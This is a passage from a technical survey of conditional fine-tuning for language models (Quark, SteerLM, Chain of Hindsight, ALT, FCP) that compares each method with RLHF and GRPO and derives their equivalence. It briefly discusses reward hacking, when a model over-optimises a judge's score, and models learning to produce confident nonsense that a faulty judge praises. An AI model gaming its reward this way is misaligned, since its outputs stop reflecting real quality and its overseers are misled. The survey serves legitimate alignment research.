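For the toxicity test, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text. The model then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts. The last column of the table gives the perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model. A low value suggests fluent text.

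| Model | Highest toxicity among 25 continuations (average) | Chance that at least one of 25 is toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

The toxicity columns use the same Perspective API that provided the reward, so they mainly show how well each method optimized that reward. Human raters saw less of a difference: when they compared Quark with PPO on these prompts, they judged each method's text less toxic than the other's 12% of the time. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline. The raters did judge Quark's text more fluent more often than PPO's (28% against 18%). On creative-writing prompts, which were not used in training, Quark also had a small lead on toxicity (15% against 8%).

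A second experiment, on sentiment, had similar results. When a prompt was negative, GPT-2 Large never produced a positive continuation. PPO raised the share of positive continuations to 43.1% and Quark to 46.6%, again according to the classifier that had supplied the reward. Quark trains on labels and has no value network, so it is notable that it seems to have at least matched PPO on these tasks, though it is much less clear whether it did better.

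### Several ratings at once

All of Quark's tokens refer to one scale. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote seven ratings into the prompt, each from 0 to 9: quality, toxicity, humour, creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. They objected that RLHF merges such qualities into one number during training, so users can't adjust them separately afterwards. Someone writing video game dialogue, for example, may want a rude character.

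The ratings came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset in which people had rated the responses in conversations. Some raters are stricter than others, and many useful datasets have no such ratings at all. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the rating. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict the seven ratings from a prompt and a response. The loss covers only the tokens of the rating string.
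2. This attribute prediction model labels the training data, including about 350,000 conversations from a dataset that had only comparisons.
3. The base model learns to produce each response given the prompt and the rating string. This time the loss covers only the response.
4. The resulting model answers the training prompts again, with rating strings that ask for a quality of 9. The attribute prediction model rates the new responses, and a second round of fine-tuning pairs each one with the ratings it received.

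For the bread question, the string for the wrong answer B might be "quality:2,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:1,violence:0,helpfulness:2,not_appropriate:0" (again with invented numbers). The model learns to produce B when given the question and this string. In their tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. A user who wants a joke can raise the humour rating.

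The first three steps use existing responses, so the model isn't learning from its own attempts. Hindsight relabelling in the strict sense happens only in the last step. If the prompt asked for a quality of 9 and the response earned a 6, the new training example contains the 6. Seven ratings with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, most of which can never occur in training. When sampling new responses, Dong and colleagues used only combinations that appeared in the labelled data.

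With GPT-4 as the judge, the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model received a total of 655.75 points on 80 prompts, against 629.25 for ChatGPT 3.5, an RLHF model. This difference is weak evidence about the training method, because the two systems had different base models and different data. The open RLHF model in the comparison also had a different, smaller base model. A fair test would train the same base model with SteerLM and with RLHF, using the same judgements.

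SteerLM removes reinforcement learning from the pipeline but keeps a learned model that rates responses. Dong and colleagues compare this attribute prediction model to a reward model, and the main difference is that it returns seven numbers. NVIDIA, where the team worked, continued to develop the method. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with nine ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA has published a tutorial for training such a model.

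*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM training does not explicitly force responses to match the requested ratings. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards those that a reward model scores as consistent with the request. This makes SteerLM more accurate in principle, but it also brings back some of the components the method was meant to avoid.

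*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which proposes a competing method, found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. The original SteerLM loss has no KL penalty to prevent this. But the paper's implementation differed from NVIDIA's, so the result may not carry over to the original.

### Two outputs in one sequence

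Quark and SteerLM need a score for each output, and a comparison between two outputs doesn't supply one. Labelling the winner "good" and the loser "bad" is simple but misleading if both are good and one is slightly better. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) instead puts both outputs into one training sequence together with the feedback. This method, also from UC Berkeley, appeared online just before HIR.

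Suppose someone writes a long post about a flatmate who keeps eating food that she has labelled, and asks how to stop this without moving out. A model has written two summaries, and a labeller prefers the second. A program picks a feedback template at random and fills it in:

| Part of the sequence | Text | Does it count towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The post, followed by a request for a summary | No |
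| Feedback | "A bad summary is" | No |
| First output | "My flatmate eats my food, so I'm moving out." | Yes, according to the paper's formula |
| Feedback | "a good summary is" | No |
| Second output | "My flatmate keeps eating food I've labelled. How can I stop this without moving out?" | Yes |

The model predicts the second summary from the post, the first summary and both pieces of feedback, so it can learn from the contrast between the summaries, in this case that the first gets the ending wrong. The loss excludes the feedback phrases because the model would otherwise learn to write them, and might follow a good summary with "a bad summary is". Other templates put the better output first or describe one output as less preferred than the other. Liu and colleagues note that people could write the feedback freely, but in the experiments it always came from templates and ratings.

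When the model is used, it completes a prompt that ends with positive feedback, such as "A good summary:", and has no earlier output to improve on. It therefore matters which outputs the model was trained on, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula includes every token of every output, but its description of the training procedure averages the loss over the last output only. If only the last output counts, the model would practise writing good summaries only after seeing another summary, and would have to generalise to a prompt without one. If every output counts, the templates that start with the better output exactly match the prompt the model is given in use.

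A model that sees one output while learning to produce another can also get a low loss by copying from the first, since two summaries of the same post often share many words. To make copying harder, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also mixed in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues had done for InstructGPT, and did the same for the baselines.

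The training data combined three public sets of human comparisons, covering answers to questions, dialogues and summaries. The base models included GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For the main test, 75 labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy, coherence and coverage. The table gives the average over the three criteria, in per cent:

| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
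|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| Conditional fine-tuning with one label | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 |

Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of the comparisons with RLHF, excluding ties. Its lead was smallest on accuracy (38.7% to 31.8%) and largest on coverage (49.2% to 28.9%). The middle row may be the most informative because it isolates the effect of adding a second output. In that row, Chain of Hindsight won about 59% of the comparisons, again excluding ties, so the contrast between outputs seems to help.

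The two margins are so similar that a single label was probably about as good as RLHF in this test. On an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, RLHF came second and the single label a close third. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and the other baselines, which makes this comparison more credible than the one in the HIR paper.

Liu and colleagues report that labellers again preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF in a dialogue test. Because live chats would have cost too much, the team took recorded conversations and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the model under test. The person's messages stayed the same, so a message could respond to a reply that had been replaced. This affects both models equally, but the test measures the quality of single replies more than the ability to hold a conversation.

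### Labels in pretraining since 2025

More recent work has returned to labels in pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that filtered pretraining text, rewrote it and tagged it for harmfulness. It also cites 2025 research that labelled documents with metadata such as their source. The paper's own method extends Korbak's two tokens to a vocabulary of 844 features.

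Castillo and colleagues explain with a simple formula why a label can give better control than a prompt. Let $f$ be some property of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model doesn't know $f$, so its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

$$\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_f w_f \, \pi(y_t \mid f, y_{<t})$$

The weight $w_f$ is the probability of property $f$ given the text so far, so anyone who writes part of that text can shift it. Suppose $f$ is "good" or "bad", and the next word is an insult with probability 0.01 in good text and 0.6 in bad text. If a hostile prompt makes the two equally likely, an ordinary model produces the insult with probability about 0.3. A model with the label "good" in its input can use the 0.01 directly. Real models will follow the label less perfectly, especially if it conflicts with the text.

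Korbak's tokens are in the same sequence as the text, so the text can still compete with them. In Mancelle-3B, the larger of two models that Castillo and colleagues trained, a separate network processes the labels. The part that writes text can use the output of this network but cannot change the network itself. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them interpretable. For each segment of training text, the input lists some features that are present and some that are absent. The loss has one term for the text and another for predicting the next segment's features.

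In use, the model predicts the features of each new segment, but users can specify some of them. In the tests, Mancelle-3B was easier to steer than comparable open models steered with prompts or direct changes to their internal activity. It also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. A 400-million-parameter version beat a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe, which is better evidence that the design made the difference.

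These labels describe a text's content, not anyone's judgement of it, so they are feedback only in a loose sense. They also have to be in place before pretraining starts, so Castillo and colleagues chose a broad vocabulary. Adding a forgotten label to a small hand-picked set would mean retraining the model from scratch.

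## Written criticism as the condition

HIR, Quark and SteerLM take their labels from a list that researchers fixed before training. Written criticism needs no such list, because a judge can comment on whatever matters in a particular output. A language model can already read the comment, so the training program can put it into the prompt unchanged. A first attempt at this failed in 2024, but a second in 2025 roughly matched GRPO on reasoning tasks.

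### What a score leaves out

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number is a poor summary of criticism. They give two remarks that might both become a reward of 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos". An algorithm that receives only the 0.8 can't learn that one response needs cutting and the other needs proofreading. Information is also lost when the judge is a language model that writes out its reasons before giving a score, because training normally uses only the score.

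Some feedback has no obvious numerical score. A user who replies "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" hasn't given a rating, and to score mixed feedback, someone has to decide how much typos count against a correct answer. Scores from different tasks are also hard to put on one scale. Praise is much easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a difficult programming task, so training on both can give a model a lopsided signal.

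These arguments are stronger against a single score than against numerical feedback in general. SteerLM's separate ratings could distinguish a redundant response from a careless one. GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt, which removes much of the difference between easy and hard tasks. Vague feedback is also uninformative as text. "I'm so happy" has no natural score, but it doesn't show the model what was good either. The clearest advantage of text is that nobody has to choose the rating scales in advance.

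The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress a judge's words, from RLHF's comparisons, which compress them most, to criticism in the prompt. According to the survey, no theory yet predicts when the extra detail is worth the resources it requires, so the case for it depends on experiments.

### Preset phrases in ALT

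*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* introduced ALT, which runs almost the same loop as Quark but uses words as labels. For toxicity, ALT sorts outputs into five quantiles by Perspective API score, as Quark does, and labels them "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". At inference, the prompt begins with "nontoxic".

ALT's words seem to have worked better than Quark's tokens. The average highest toxicity among 25 continuations was 0.082 for ALT and 0.148 for Quark. Both methods divide outputs into five groups by score, so ALT's words carry no more information about an output than Quark's tokens do. Any gain presumably comes from the model's earlier training on words such as "nontoxic". The comparison also favours ALT because it was trained on scores from the version of the API that graded it, while Quark was trained on scores from an older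 version. The change of version also affects the paper's claim of a 62% reduction compared with PPO, which compares ALT's new measurement with PPO's old one of 0.218. When the ALT team measured Quark again, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without any change to the model.

The summarisation test was cleaner, because the team trained its own version of Quark with the same reward model. The labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 chose ALT's summaries over PPO's half the time, and Quark's over PPO's 36% of the time. ALT used about 19,000 training prompts to PPO's 116,000, but it sampled 96 summaries for each prompt it drew, so it needed fewer prompts but not necessarily less computation.

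In a dialogue test, GPT-3.5 labelled each reply with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". The share of replies with the best label rose by 49% during training, and the share of harmful ones fell by half.

ALT failed in its only test of free-form criticism, in which GPT-3.5 could write anything about each summary. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The team noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and suspected that this caused the failure. Another possible cause is that free-form remarks rarely repeat, so the single phrase used in the prompt after training may resemble few of the training labels.

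### The feedback-conditional policy

A year later, Luo and colleagues made free-form criticism work with a stronger judge, using a method they call the feedback-conditional policy (FCP). The idea comes from image generation. A model trained on pictures of "a banana and an apple on the table" and "a man surfing on an ocean wave" can draw a banana surfing, although it has never seen one. Similarly, a model trained on answers described as "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might be able to produce one that is correct and concise, even if such answers are rare in its training data.

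The offline stage uses outputs from the reference policy:

1. The reference policy answers each training question, and the judge writes a criticism of the answer.
2. A program puts the criticism in front of the question, between two new marker tokens.
3. Supervised training makes the answer more probable given the criticism and the question.

With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for the criticism, the objective is

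$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y, c)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

This is plain maximum-likelihood training, without HIR's extra terms or Quark's KL penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model reweights each answer's probability under the reference policy by how likely the answer is to draw that criticism.

The online stage lets the model learn from its own attempts at good answers:

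1. A program draws a praising remark from a pool and puts it in front of the question, and the model samples an answer.
2. The judge writes a fresh criticism of this answer.
3. The program replaces the praise with the fresh criticism, and supervised training makes the answer more probable given what the judge actually wrote. The updated model then produces the next batch.

The replacement in step 3 is the hindsight relabelling. If the praise stayed in the prompt, the model would learn to associate praise with whatever it writes.

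### One coding question through both stages

Luo and colleagues illustrate FCP with the instruction to write a Python function, `flatten(lst)`, that returns a flat list of integers. Suppose the function has to turn `[1, [2, [3]]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. (The answers and criticisms below are invented.) In the offline stage, the reference policy writes

```python
def flatten(lst):
    return [n for part in lst for n in part]
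```

This removes one level of nesting and fails on lists like the example. In the online stage, the prompt contains praise, and the model writes

```python
import re
def flatten(lst):
    return [int(s) for s in re.findall(r"-?\d+", str(lst))]
```

This version converts the whole list to text and picks out the numbers. It returns the right result, but it is an odd way to do the job.

| | Offline answer | Online answer |
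|---|---|---|
| Criticism in the prompt when the model writes | None | "Correct and clear; concise and logically sound." |
| Criticism the judge writes | "Clear and concise, but incorrect and incomplete." | "Correct and concise, but unclear and fragile." |
| Criticism in the training example | "Clear and concise, but incorrect and incomplete." | "Correct and concise, but unclear and fragile." |

The first example can teach the model what concise code looks like, despite the wrong result. The second teaches it to associate the text trick with mixed reviews. When the model is conditioned on full praise, the trick becomes less likely only indirectly, as the model learns other answers that earned full praise.

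### The comparison with GRPO

The experiments covered mathematics and general reasoning; coding was only an illustration. The model trained was Qwen2.5-7B-base, an open model without instruction training. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer. In response to a single prompt, it wrote an informal reaction in the style of a user and an assessment in the style of a professional reviewer, and gave a score from 0 to 10. FCP trained on the reviewer-style assessment and GRPO on the score, so both methods learned from the same judge. Filtered fine-tuning used a correctness check instead.

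The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, which was not part of the training.

| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
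| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

Offline FCP did slightly worse than filtered fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise, since FCP trains on every answer. The online stage then added 9.9 points in mathematics and 4.3 in general reasoning, which brought FCP level with GRPO.

The result supports calling FCP level with GRPO, but nothing stronger. FCP led on three of the five mathematics benchmarks and trailed on two. Two of the five are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and solving one more AIME problem would raise the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points, more than twice FCP's lead. FCP's score also depended heavily on its settings. The 38.7 came from a run with four training updates per batch of new answers. With one update per batch, the default in the ablations, FCP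 reached 35.3. Smaller batches raised this to 37.7, and drawing a separate praising remark for each answer, instead of one per question, lowered it to 34.1.

GRPO may also have performed below its potential, because its reward here was a small language model's overall rating. In mathematics, the reward is usually an exact check against the known answer.

### How the model responds to different criticism

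To test whether the model had learned what the criticism meant, Luo and colleagues put four different remarks in front of the questions in MATH500, a set of competition-style problems:

| Remark in the prompt | Correct (%) | Answers containing code (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 | 605 |
| Damning: incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1 | 55.6 | 1,442 |
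| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 | 722 |
| Correct and clear, but with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 | 659 |

The model follows the remarks, and this ability comes from the training, not just from the base model's understanding of English. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scored between 76 and 78 whichever remark its prompt told it to expect.

Luo and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that a model can train on bad answers without getting worse when the prompt asks for good ones. That seems right, since the base model scored 63.8. But filtered fine-tuning reached 69.2 without the bad answers, so this test shows no benefit from keeping them.

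The last row shows a limit to this kind of control. When the remark calls the answer correct but also asks for code, accuracy is almost 15 points lower than under plain praise. Asking for code apparently steers the model towards a method it is worse at.

In the online stage, when the pool of praise included words like "concise", the answers got shorter and shorter and the training loss became unstable. The likely reason is a feedback loop. The model writes a short answer because the prompt mentions concision, the judge labels the answer concise, and training strengthens the link between the word and short answers, so the next batch is shorter still. This shortening is harmful because hard mathematics usually needs long working. Once Luo and colleagues removed remarks about length from the pool, the answers grew steadily longer, as they typically do with GRPO.

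Another ablation replaced the reviewer's assessments in both stages with the user-style reactions, which were colloquial and unspecific, such as "I have no idea what you were trying to say". Average accuracy in mathematics was 32.8, compared with 35.3 for reviewer-style criticism in the same setup and 27.0 for the base model. This is promising because people leave many such comments for free. However, the prompt for the simulated user also contained the reference answer. Real users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so their reactions would probably be less reliable.

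Unreliable criticism is particularly dangerous for this kind of training. Luo and colleagues require only that feedback be "non-deceptive", but if a judge praises confident nonsense, the model will produce it when the prompt contains praise. Tayal and colleagues likewise warn that models trained on criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

### Where scores came back in

According to Luo and colleagues, FCP matches the baselines "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This is true of the algorithm but not of the experiment. For the offline stage, the base model wrote eight answers to each question. A correctness check removed the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and a program then picked one right and one wrong answer for the judge to criticise. For the online stage, the judge's scores determined which remarks went into the pool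 of praise.

The offline selection may matter more than the pool, since a person could write a few dozen praising remarks by hand. The selection guaranteed that half the training answers were correct. Without it, a hard task would supply very few answers that earned praise. FCP might still work in that case, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

The criticism also contained little of the detail that a score supposedly throws away. The judge had to write the reviewer's summary using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where an answer went wrong or how it could improve, so it could not point out a division by zero on line 73, for example. The resulting summaries were close to SteerLM ratings in words, covering correctness, rigour, completeness and clarity. FCP was not compared with HIR's two instructions, "correct" and "wrong", on the same answers, so it is unclear how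 much of its result depends on having written criticism at all. The gap between reviewer-style and user-style feedback suggests that the content of the criticism matters to some degree.

Short remarks were enough for FCP but not for critique fine-tuning, which Luo and colleagues also tried. Critique fine-tuning trains the model to write the criticism, given the question and the answer. With the same remarks, its average in mathematics was 9.1, far below the untrained model's. A model that practises only one-line reviews may well get worse at writing solutions.

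### Lower scores at equal accuracy

During online training, the judge's scores for FCP rose quickly at first but then fell behind GRPO's, although the two models were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that FCP avoids over-optimisation (reward hacking). This is plausible because GRPO, unlike FCP, trains directly on the score.

There are more ordinary explanations for GRPO's higher scores. The score was for overall quality, whereas the mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so GRPO's answers may have scored higher because they were clearer or more complete. FCP also aims for answers typical of those that received praise, which presumably included answers scored 8 as well as 10.

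Sampling could also contribute, because the scores are for answers sampled at random during training, while the accuracy tests always took the most probable token. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that score well, so its random samples may be closer in quality to its best answers than FCP's samples are to FCP's best. Having people, or a different judge, rate answers from both models that reach the same result would help separate these explanations from reward hacking.

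### Criticism alongside a reward

No one seems to have independently replicated FCP so far. The work that followed in 2026 mostly kept the reward and supplemented it with criticism.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with criticism from a much larger Qwen model. The learner answers a question, reads the criticism and tries again. The aim is to improve its first attempts, since users won't normally supply criticism. Ordinary GRPO over both attempts hardly helped. On a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the model trained this way solved 35.2% on the first attempt, compared with 37.3% for GRPO without any criticism. Adding a second training task, in which the model predicts the criticism, raised the figure to 88.0%, so the task that ruined Luo and colleagues' model can be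 very useful alongside a reward and with more detailed criticism. A separate method, which trains the model to produce its corrected answer straight away, reached 80.2%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, for example from 52.6% to 56.7% on MATH500.

Song and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that is missing for FCP. They replaced the criticism with a one-sentence verdict on whether the previous answer was correct, and the method that learns from corrected answers did clearly worse. This is good evidence that detailed criticism contains useful information that a verdict lacks, but it doesn't show that FCP can use that information. A model that revises its answer can act on a remark about a specific mistake, while FCP only learns which answers tend to receive such remarks.

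In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite position to Luo and colleagues. They hold that criticism should guide new attempts but never serve as the training signal. Their method uses criticism only when every answer in a group is wrong, which is when GRPO learns nothing. A judge summarises what went wrong, the model tries again with this summary in its reasoning, and training goes ahead only if a program confirms that at least one new answer is correct. Starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B base model as FCP, MulFeRL averaged 46.3 on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, against 39.6 for GRPO. Song and colleagues' method of predicting the criticism scored 39.1 in this test, so its advantage over GRPO did not carry over. Neither paper uses FCP as a baseline, and the published averages cannot be compared because the training data differ.

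Other groups have tried to get more out of each criticism. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of the criticism to the words it refers to and turns the match into a training signal for those words. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines outside criticism with information from the model's other attempts at the same prompt, since different attempts fail in different ways. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the judge supplies both a reward and a criticism, and the model trains on its original and revised answers together.

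The judge may limit how much the model improves. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that criticism from a fixed judge sped up early training but soon stopped helping, with training accuracy levelling off at about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for GRPO. Its remedy is to train the judge too, rewarding it for criticism that leads to better answers.

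## What conditioning on good feedback optimises, and in what sense it is reward-free

Conditional fine-tuning trains a model to imitate outputs of every quality, each with its feedback in the prompt, and users later ask for the approved kind. Although the training objective does not maximise approval, in the ideal case this method produces exactly the policy that RLHF would produce with one particular reward and one particular strength of KL penalty. This equivalence makes it easier to judge the claims that these methods are reward-free and that they therefore avoid reward hacking.

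### The policy that conditioning produces

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt $x$ and a judge gives feedback on the answer. The judge may react differently to the same answer each time, so let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ receives feedback $c$. Approval is denoted $c^+$ and could be a "good" token, an instruction to answer correctly or a praising remark. The probability that a sampled answer is $y$ and earns approval is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c^+ \mid x, y)$.

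The training examples with approval in the prompt are the answers that earned it. On average, the cross-entropy loss on these examples is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of them. Bayes' rule gives this share:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c^+) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c^+ \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(c^+ \mid x, y')}$$

The denominator is the approval rate, the fraction of all answers to this prompt that the judge approves. Luo and colleagues derive the formula for FCP, but it also holds when the feedback isn't written text. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for policies conditioned on a return, such as Decision Transformer.

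An invented prompt with only three possible outputs shows what the formula does:

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | Chance of approval | Approved answers per 1,000 samples | Probability after one round | Probability after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 120 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

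The judge approves 270 of the 1,000 answers, and 90 of these are the third output, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.33. The approval rate rises from 27% to 50%. The second output is now the most likely because the reference policy rarely produced the third, even though the judge is far more likely to approve the third. A model asked for approved output gives a typical approved answer, which isn't necessarily the best answer it could give.

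In a second round, the model answers with approval in its prompt, the judge reacts to the new answers, and training repeats. The third output becomes the most likely, and the approval rate reaches 69%.

### The same policy from RLHF

For a single prompt, the basic RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) has the solution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

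where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log (Z \pi^* / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and substitute it into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

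The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence about which outputs are good, so the optimal policy is the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and notes that researchers who treat control as a form of inference already knew the result. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model would then lose its variety even if the reward were perfect.

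Conditioning on approval gives the same policy as RLHF if the reward is the logarithm of the approval probability and $\beta$ is 1:

$$r(x, y) = \log p(c^+ \mid x, y), \quad \beta = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x, c^+)$$

In the example, the three outputs have rewards of −2.30, −0.92 and −0.11. A policy that always gave the third output would have the highest average reward, but its KL penalty would be 2.30. Its total would be −2.41, which is worse than the unchanged reference policy's −1.67. The policy after one round has an average reward of −0.95 and a penalty of 0.36. Its total of −1.31 is the best any policy can achieve.

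The reward is the logarithm of an output's chance of approval, so raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. If the judge never approves an output, its reward is minus infinity and the trained model never produces it. Conditioning is therefore good at removing outputs that the judge almost always rejects, but it distinguishes only weakly between those it usually approves. A reward model trained on comparisons has a different scale, so RLHF in practice can weight these improvements differently.

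### Why samples of feedback are enough

The two methods share a target but approach it by minimising different quantities. The KL divergence between two policies depends on which one supplies the outputs for the average. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi^*$ for the target, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\Big[\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

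RLHF minimises the reverse divergence, which requires $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ for each output the model generates during training. A judge gives only a verdict, and one approval of the second output isn't enough to tell that its chance of approval is 0.4. A trained scorer can estimate the log-probability. Reinforcement learning can also use the raw verdict as a reward of 1 or 0, but it then maximises the approval probability instead of its logarithm.

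Conditional fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, which needs outputs drawn from the target. These are easy to get because the reference policy's approved answers are samples from the target. In the table, the 270 approved answers contain the three outputs in the target's proportions. The training program can copy these proportions without knowing the approval probabilities, and it needs only one verdict per answer. Luo and colleagues extend this to all feedback. An answer that drew a particular criticism is a sample from the policy conditioned on that criticism, so no answer has to be thrown away.

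The direction of the divergence matters because real models can't match the target perfectly, and the two directions penalise different mistakes. A model that never produces the first output but produces the other two in the right proportions has a reverse divergence of only 0.25 from the one-round target. Its forward divergence is infinite, because the target sometimes produces an output to which the model gives zero probability. Forward training therefore tends to leave some probability on poor outputs, whereas reverse training tends to drop good outputs that are less common.

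Korbak and colleagues point to a related method that minimises a forward divergence and gets results comparable to RLHF's. Since reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degenerates, they conclude that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a good target distribution, not because it maximises reward. This argument also supports conditional fine-tuning, although methods with the same target may not approximate it equally well.

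In experiments, return-conditioned policies can miss their targets by a lot. Wachi and colleagues tested a version of Decision Transformer that takes two targets, a total reward and a total safety cost. On some tasks the actual cost exceeded the requested cost, and on others the policy was far more cautious than it needed to be. They proved that the gap between the requested and actual totals consists mainly of a random part, which shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded attempts, and a small bias. The proof assumes, among other things, that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the requested totals can occur in the data. The second assumption also matters for language models, because if no answer to a prompt ever earns approval, the formula divides zero by zero and the model's response depends on how it generalises from other prompts.

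### Repeated rounds as a weaker KL penalty

Each exact round multiplies the probability of an output by its chance of approval and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c^+ \mid x, y)^k \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k \log p(c^+ \mid x, y)}$$

This is the RLHF solution for the same logarithmic reward with $\beta = 1/k$. Two rounds correspond to half the KL penalty and ten rounds to a tenth of it. In the example, ten rounds would give the third output a probability of 99.9%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong KL penalty in RLHF as making the update on the evidence modest. $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, so ten rounds aren't comparable to an RLHF run with $\beta = 0.1$ and a different reward.

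The result depends on several assumptions, and the actual methods break most of them:

- The model fits the data of each round exactly. This would take unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network.
- Each round trains only on new answers, which the model samples at temperature 1 with approval in the prompt. Quark also keeps the outputs of earlier rounds.
- Approval is one fixed condition, and the judge's standards stay the same. Quark raises the standard whenever it sorts its pool again, and FCP draws from many praising remarks.
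- The loss contains nothing except the cross-entropy. Quark adds a KL penalty, and HIR adds a contrastive term and an entropy term.

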